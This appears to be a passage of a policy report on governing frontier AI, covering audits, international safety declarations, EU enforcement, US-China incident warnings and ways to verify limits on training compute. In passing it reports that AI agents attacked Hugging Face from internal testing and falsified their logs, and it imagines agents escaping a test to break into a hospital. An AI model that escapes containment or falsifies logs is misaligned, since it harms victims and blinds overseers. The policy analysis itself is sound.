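OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out similar laws and Congress then turns their common features into a national law that overrides state rules on the same frontier risks. The proposal includes yearly independent audits like those in Illinois. It would also require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the federal testing centre, although CAISI could not block them.

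Illinois already allows part of this plan. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own requirements if the federal requirements are equivalent, including independent audits. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary and does not require equivalent incident reporting.

A single national law would spare developers from filing similar reports in several states and would protect people in states that have no such law. But OpenAI's version could miss incidents involving models in internal use, such as the Hugging Face attack, which came from internal testing. Its proposed duty to report incidents covers deployed models, while the Illinois form includes a specific question about whether an incident involved a model in internal use. OpenAI does propose separate outside assessments of internal use, but periodic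 assessments would not replace prompt warnings about incidents.

In an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws long before CAISI has the tests and staff to replace them. Developers might then answer to neither the states nor CAISI for some years. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is working.

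The federal government has so far tried harder to remove state AI rules than to adopt them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so these laws remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

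In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal duty to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act is another federal proposal. Neither is known to have become law.

### Liability, and who should do the testing

OpenAI's blueprint would keep developers accountable for "severe harms" and rejects "blanket safe harbors", meaning general protection from lawsuits. Khan objects that this leaves the hard questions open. Most liability law depends on whether someone behaved carelessly, while the blueprint focuses on how bad the harm was. The blueprint also does not explain who could sue, or whether a developer that followed the rules would be immune or only have some evidence that it was careful.

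The history of SB 813 supports her criticism. California's legislators tried immunity, then a presumption of reasonable care, and then settled on treating an audit as evidence. Each choice would give a developer a different reason to take an auditor's warning seriously. Under full immunity, a developer would mainly want the certificate. Since CAISI could not block a release under OpenAI's plan, much of a developer's reason to heed a warning would have to come from the threat of liability, and Congress would need to define that liability before anyone could rely on it.

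Khan also questions whether private companies should do the assessments. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine. She counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for a government team to assess directly. Such a team might be ready sooner than a new industry of certified assessors, and developers would not be paying it for its assessments.

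This is a strong argument for technical testing. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models from several developers, and some of the information needed to judge biological or cyber risks is classified. But five developers can produce many models, and CAISI's $10 million a year is far too little to examine them all. The draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year. Khan thinks the main difficulties at that level would be paying enough to attract experts and setting up secure computers for classified work.

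Political interference, which the British institute has already experienced, is a larger risk. If CAISI were the only assessor, a president could weaken oversight of every developer at once.

Unlike technical testing, the Illinois audit compares a company's conduct with its written policy, which private auditors do in many industries. Congress could therefore give the technical tests to CAISI and leave compliance audits to private firms, with a public body choosing the firm and collecting the fee from the developer. This would prevent a developer from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked, which SB 315 allows.

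## Coalitions of governments without the United States and China

American states can bind developers that operate on their territory. Most other governments host no leading developer, and in 2026 some of them tried to gain influence by acting together. They issued two joint statements on frontier AI, in September and November, that are not legally binding. The European Union has a binding law that covers the same companies in 27 countries.

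### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first statement on 21 September. Støre said it was a response to concerns that AI companies' own representatives had raised, and he compared the institution he wanted to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

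*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, originally had 22 signatories. One was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The others represented 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed a day later. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

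The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company could claim to comply by requiring its own staff to run tests, which many developers already do.

The second request was for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. This matters to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which can't expect a frontier developer to negotiate with them individually.

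Finally, the leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Before it could convene states this way, governments would have to agree on the thresholds, and someone would have to test new models and report the results. Hindustan Times notes that the call sets no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call.

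Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked his AI minister whether Canada was leading the international effort, the minister pointed mainly to Canadian legislation and research funding (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought about 50 people together on 9 November, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a second statement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). This time companies signed alongside governments.

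Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories that Canada's government announced. The six governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The four research and civil society organisations are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

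Five of the six governments had signed the September call, and France was the only new one. The other 15 countries behind that call, including Germany, Singapore and Australia, did not sign. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign either.

Some countries took part in the meeting without signing. The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone joined the discussion, as did the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* does not list their countries among the signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the list that Canada's government announced. According to the UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and promised to put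 AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (ABC Color, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the commitments. The table compares them with the September text.

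| Subject | September call | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory testing before release, plus independent evaluation | A common framework for evaluating models; developers help qualified independent experts assess them |
| Risks to test for | Not specified | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
| Publication | Transparent safety protocols | Developers disclose capabilities, limits and known risks; non-sensitive test results go into a public repository |
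| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Signatories strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents |
| Stopping a model | Nothing | Developers set up ways to interrupt their models |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments plan secure, confidential channels |
| Liability | Nothing | Policymakers clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |
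| New institution | UN members explore one | Signatories study a mechanism for cooperation |

The Paris call is more practical. A repository with results in a standard format would let outsiders compare models and see which developers had published nothing. The liability commitment addresses a problem that companies cannot solve alone, since only governments can decide whether a hospital in Norway can claim damages for an attack by an American company's agents. But the signatories dropped the September call's demand for mandatory testing and reduced the plan for a UN institution to a study of possible cooperation.

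Neither statement created a body to follow it up. The closest equivalent is the international network of testing institutes, whose work the Paris signatories intend to use. Canada and France belong to it, and Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU, but Norway and Bahrain are not members. In a commentary summarised by PYMNTS, LaForge and Orr suggest that middle powers prepare a common safety agenda for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

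Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's account of the call contains no timetable or penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the call may have changed little for them. It could matter more to the smaller signatories, which have made fewer such promises.

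Some of the signatories also have ties to one another. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Global News, and $150 million in the safety research of Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero. A government that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to regulate it leniently, so a common standard would be more credible if the other governments helped check Canadian companies.

### The European Union's binding rules

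Al Bayan notes that the EU had no official representative at the Paris meeting. The EU already had the power to enforce much of what the participants were discussing. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Google and Meta therefore have duties under EU law even though they stayed out of the Paris call.

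Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of most open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties.

The law places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model above its 10²⁵-operation threshold. The Commission can also designate other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. Finally, it must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

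The Act gives little detail on how to do these things. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to provide it, and the Commission published the Code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The developer must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer has five days to make a first report.

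Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that rejects the code still has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in another way.

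On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model's normal interface or its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the largest penalty for a first violation in Illinois.

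As of early December 2026, the Commission is not publicly known to have fined a developer of a general-purpose model or forced one to withdraw a model. It has had these powers for only four months, and a developer is entitled to see and answer the Commission's case before being fined, so the absence of penalties does not mean much yet. The EU's courts can also cancel or reduce a fine. Outsiders cannot see whether the AI Office has already persuaded companies to make changes in private.

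The law has two limits. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a developer can submit its report and release the model without waiting for an answer. The duties also apply only to models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. It is unclear, for example, whether the Act would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, a company with French founders and offices in Paris.

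### Selling safety tests as the price of entry

LaForge and Orr want a wider group of countries to use the same kind of pressure. They propose that middle powers combine their markets and admit a frontier model only if it has passed pre-release testing and an independent audit. They mention India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. The countries would also share testing facilities and monitor incidents together.

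The coalition would first have to decide which models to cover, probably by the computation used to train them or by their performance on dangerous tasks. It would then choose tests and accept the results from any approved institute, so that a developer could have each model tested only once. Each government would have to pass its own law banning the sale of untested models, because customs officers and courts cannot enforce a joint declaration. Selling includes providing access over the internet, so if a developer ignored the ban, regulators would need to act against its local customers, cloud providers or payments.

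Most of the large markets on LaForge and Orr's list are not yet part of the coalition. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories of the September call. Countries that have not agreed to a voluntary statement may hesitate to ban a popular American product.

Developers have changed or withheld products because of rules in a single market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. In 2024, Meta instead withheld its open-weight models that could process images from release to people and companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The changes in Italy cost OpenAI little, and other European regulators were considering similar action. Meta was giving its models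 away, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them.

### A developer's decision

Suppose a developer's new model will sell for 12 months before a better one replaces it. The developer expects a profit of $10 million a month in each of ten countries, or $120 million per country over the year. To sell the model there, it must spend $100 million on testing and audits and wait two months. It could instead release a weaker model that the rules do not cover, which would be available immediately but earn half as much.

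If only one country has the rule, the developer can sell the full model there for ten months and earn $100 million. Testing also costs $100 million, so nothing is left. The developer would therefore choose the weaker model, which would bring in $60 million.

If all ten countries adopt the rule and accept the same test, ten months of sales bring in $1 billion. After paying for the test once, the developer has $900 million, compared with $600 million from the weaker model, so it now complies. But if each country requires its own $100 million test, testing costs the whole $1 billion, and the developer again makes more from the weaker model. The coalition's influence depends as much on sharing a test as on the number of customers.

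| Developer's choice | One country | Ten countries, separate tests | Ten countries, one shared test | One shared test, worldwide delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | $0 | $0 | $900 million | $500 million |
| Release a weaker model | $60 million | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Withdraw | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*All figures are invented.*

The last column assumes that the coalition requires testing before the model is released anywhere in the world. If the developer earns $200 million a month in other countries, a two-month delay there costs another $400 million, and complying is no longer the best choice. Faster testing would make complying more profitable. With a worldwide delay of one month, complying would earn $800 million: $1.1 billion from the coalition, minus $100 million for testing and $200 million in lost sales elsewhere.

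In this example, the developer never does better by withdrawing from the market than by offering the weaker model, because it can offer that model at no extra cost. Withdrawing becomes attractive if the rules cover every useful model, or if the developer fears that an audit will expose trade secrets worth more than its sales in that market.

The developer could also break the law by selling the full model without testing, which would earn it $1.2 billion minus any fine. Complying would earn it $900 million. If its worldwide turnover is $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, so a fine alone would deter the developer only if it thinks the chance of paying the maximum is at least 50%. If regulators could also remove the model from the market after six months, the developer would earn nothing if caught, and a 25% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. A coalition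 therefore needs the power to stop sales as well as to impose fines.

Offering a weaker model in the coalition's markets would not fully protect the people who live there, because agents running on the stronger model elsewhere could still attack computers in the coalition over the internet. Governments can use market access to influence developers, but it protects people only when developers choose to comply. Developers of open-weight models are even harder to influence this way, because those with no sales in the coalition have no profit to lose there.

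### Building frontier models together

Middle powers could reduce their dependence on foreign developers by becoming developers themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that they pool their money, computing power and researchers to build advanced models. It argues that several countries together have enough of these resources to compete, even though none of them does alone.

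Some governments have taken small steps in this direction. In April 2026 Canada and Finland agreed to explore working together on frontier models with safety built into the design, according to AI Governance Tracker. In March 2026 the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) set out similar ambitions, but neither agreement creates a joint developer.

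Competing at the frontier would be expensive but affordable for a coalition of governments. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A serious competitor would also have to pay for many smaller experiments for each of these runs, a staff of expensive researchers, and enough chips to serve its customers. The EU's plan for "gigafactories", large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, involves a €20 billion fund. That is about 0.1% of the EU's annual GDP, but only around 4% of the largest cloud companies' expected investment in 2026, according to an industry estimate.

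Time may be a bigger problem than money. European governments helped create Airbus around 1970, but it didn't deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003. Members of the international fusion project ITER once expected its reactor to start in 2016, but they now plan to begin research in 2034, at several times the original cost. Both projects had to divide contracts between countries, which tends to slow decisions. A joint AI developer that worked this way could fall several generations behind before finishing its first model. Its chances would be better with one management team, a fixed budget, and no rule that each country must get back what it pays in.

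Joint development could speed up the race by adding a competitor, and it would give spies more places to steal the model from. But the governments would own the model, so they could give their own testing institutes access to its training records, staff and weights. No agreement with a private developer gives a government that much access. Even a model somewhat behind the frontier would help the institutes develop better tests and train the people who run them.

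### Can they afford to disagree with Washington?

These plans all face the objection that the coalition depends on the country whose companies it wants to regulate. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two models showed the danger. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026) complained that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine". According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the order led the G7, a group of large advanced economies, to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. A country that hoped to become a trusted partner might hesitate to ban an American model.

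The US government could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The threat to restrict chip exports matters most for joint development, since American companies design most of the chips used to train frontier models. Cooperation with a friendly developer may not be enough to keep access either, as Britain's testing institute found in September.

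The coalition has some leverage of its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both of the 2026 statements. South Korean companies make much of the memory these chips need, and Japan supplies important materials. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington influence over where they go. Cutting off supplies would also hurt the coalition's own companies and leave it with fewer chips, so a threat to do so would be hard to believe in a dispute over safety tests.

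Customers are a more credible source of pressure. American developers want European and Asian revenue, and they already accept the EU's rules to earn it. The June order also weakens the case for restraint, because European users lost access to Anthropic's models even though Europe had done nothing to provoke it. Still, a ban on American products would probably make another interruption more likely.

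How much a country risks depends on what it asks of developers. Requests for test results and incident reports place little burden on a developer and give the US government little reason to intervene. A power to keep a model off the market threatens sales and may look like protectionism, especially from a government that also funds a local competitor. The coalition could weaken any accusation of protectionism by applying the same tests to models from Mistral and Cohere and to any model its members build together.

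European leaders are also trying to reduce the dependence. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, invited all EU leaders to meet technology companies in Paris on 2 December (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb Pariisiin*, 2026). The announced themes were Europe's competitiveness, technological base and ability to act independently. New data centres will take years to build, and most will still run on American chips. Until then, the EU's rules will probably work best where developers find compliance cheaper than losing European customers and the US government does not think the rules are worth contesting.

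## The US-China channel and inspection between rivals

Neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its AI developers. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a way to warn each other about serious AI incidents, a much smaller step than inspection. A limit on training would require far more than warnings, because each government would need to know what the other country's computers were doing.

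### What the governments announced

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026. That day the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same text a day later, but wrote "AI" wherever the White House had written "SI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

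They wrote of a "next" exchange because officials had already met in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system there and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run those consultations, therefore lead the AI talks too.

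The September announcement gave no opening date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each government would share. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

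### Did the November exchange happen?

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding about human control of military decisions, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry did not mention limits on military systems.

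The AI dialogue was a separate meeting. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. As of early December, neither government is known to have said that it took place, and no results are public. The incident channel is not known to be working either.

Military contacts are more regular. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. But a planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because US officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time that year.

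### Earlier contacts

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint statement and are not known to have held a second round. That year each country also co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

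Unofficial meetings went into more detail. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought together senior scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. In Venice that September they called for agreements on emergency preparedness and for more research on verification.

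These meetings gave officials ideas to draw on, but it is hard to show that they led to the channel. The attack on Hugging Face, two months before Bessent made his proposal, was probably a more direct cause.

### Why warnings come before inspections

The country where an incident begins decides whether to send a warning and what to put in it. The other country gains no right to see the model, question the developer or stop the work. Neither government has to reveal model weights or accept a limit on its companies, so the channel avoids most of the obstacles to a treaty.

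Both governments could still benefit from warning each other about AI incidents. Suppose AI agents escape from a test in California and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked the hospital, and retaliate. A prompt warning from the US would give them another explanation and might help the hospital stop the agents.

The weakness is that a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Chinese officials would want evidence, such as the developer's logs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified their logs. The American side might also hesitate to send detailed logs because they could show a rival how to exploit the same flaw.

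Governments also can't warn each other about AI incidents they don't know about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks the US and China first need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. China's cybersecurity rules give operators between one and four hours to report serious incidents, while California gives frontier developers 15 days in most cases.

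Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The choice of threshold matters because a break-in that caused no serious harm would count under Triolo's test but perhaps not under Chan's. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes both men. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US security official, who thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

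During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also established communication before inspection. They set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but they did not send inspectors to each other's missile bases until after they signed a treaty in 1987. A hotline also helps only if both sides answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

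### Counting chips

A limit on training needs more than a hotline. Suppose the two governments banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. A thousand H100s would then reach the limit in a month:

1,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

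10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Inspectors would therefore have to rule out hidden groups of about a thousand chips in countries that together own millions.

Inspection could start at the factories, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory those chips need. But no international register of AI chips exists, so each country would have to declare the chips it already owned. Nobody has tested how a rival could check such a declaration.

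Smuggling makes this harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in early December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If the chips were as fast as H100s, even 10,000 of them could reach the limit in about three days. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips might incriminate its suppliers and lose the chips, so an honest count would probably require an amnesty.

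American sales records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. Alibaba is training its next main model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. US inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, and China would expect the same access to the factories that supply American companies.

Even a perfect count would not show who was using the chips, because companies can rent them remotely. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' ability to do this. A register would therefore have to cover customers as well as owners, including customers who rent through a company in a third country.

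### Locating data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. The research group Epoch AI already uses such images, along with building permits, to track the largest sites. A centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

Satellites can help inspectors find a developer's main sites, but they may not reveal every group of chips large enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s need only about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre could supply. A country could also put its chips underground or divide them among existing buildings.

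A trusted server can help locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can make it look farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for customers that used this method, among others. The method has not been tested in an agreement between hostile states. Inspectors could not use it to locate a chip that its owner had disconnected from the internet, and they could get a false location if someone copied the chip's secret key to another computer.

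### Measuring the computing work

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Power use and network traffic provide clues, since the chips in a large training run exchange a lot of data. But much training is now reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running the model, so it can look like ordinary use from outside.

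Yonadav Shavit proposed a more exact check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The developer would keep a full record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could rerun parts of the recorded training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

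Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. As with an embedded evaluator's sample of agent runs, checking 300 chips would probably expose a secret run on 1% of the chips, but only if the list they are drawn from is complete.

Repeating the work creates another problem, because inspectors need the data and weights to do it. The two countries could use a sealed computing centre that both had examined and that released only a "match" or "no match" result. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this method on small models, but no government is known to have used it to inspect a frontier developer. Small differences between chips can also change the results slightly. If inspectors allow for too much variation, a developer may be able to hide other work within it.

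### Secure hardware

Secure hardware could provide similar evidence while showing inspectors much less. A chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement about its own condition, a process called attestation. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip unaltered.

Since the H100, Nvidia has sold a feature that lets customers confirm that a rented chip is genuine and is running approved internal software in a protected mode. The feature does not report how much training the chip has done. To check a treaty limit, the chip would also need to count its operations, link them to fingerprints of the model, and sign the total. Software could combine the totals from thousands of chips and show inspectors whether any training run had exceeded the limit, without revealing the model's weights, data or design.

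Such a system has not been tested against a government that owns the chips and can spend years taking them apart. In October 2025 American researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure server processors. They showed that the stolen keys could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. A country with such keys could sign false statements that looked genuine. Sealed cases, cameras and surprise visits would make tampering easier to detect, but they would again require inspectors on site.

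The countries would have to trust the manufacturer too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including ways to track it or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors". American officials would be just as suspicious of a statement signed by a Huawei chip.

One answer is to use several independent verification methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several methods at once, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

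The United States and China could test the equipment together on a small group of older chips, without exposing a frontier model. A good precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare monitoring methods. Two years later, a treaty the two governments had signed in 1974 to limit the size of such tests came into force.

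### A proposed ban on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for using these methods is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American nonprofit expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, to be catastrophic if companies build it with anything like current techniques. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its agreement would ban large training runs from the start, whereas the conditional treaty built on testing institutes would pause development after a bad audit.

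Its main rules depend on computation:

- A developer must report a training run of more than 10²² operations before starting it, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ operations.

Developers can estimate the size of a training run, in operations, by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, then by six. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That run would be legal, but the developer would have to report it. Llama 3.1 405B, which three testing institutes examined in 2024, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 38 times the limit. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe, but nobody could do another training run of that size.

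The agreement's chip rule applies to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would cost roughly $500,000. Owners would have to move these chips to declared sites where inspectors could monitor them. The coalition would also monitor chip factories and track new chips from production. The table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming 40% efficiency as before.

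| Number of H100s | 10²² (report) | 10²³ (limit on further training) | 10²⁴ (limit on any run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The 16-chip limit makes sense for new models, because someone with a legal private group of chips would need five years to complete a banned training run. It gives less protection against further training of existing models. Someone with the same 16 chips could pass the limit on further training in six months if they started from a powerful model whose weights were already public.

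Scher and colleagues set the limits far below the frontier because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B within the legal limit after about three and a half years.

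The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or verification harder. This ban is the agreement's most intrusive part and the hardest to check. A new training method can be written in a notebook, so inspectors can't track it the way they track chips. They would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and might end up monitoring scientists whose work had little to do with superintelligence.

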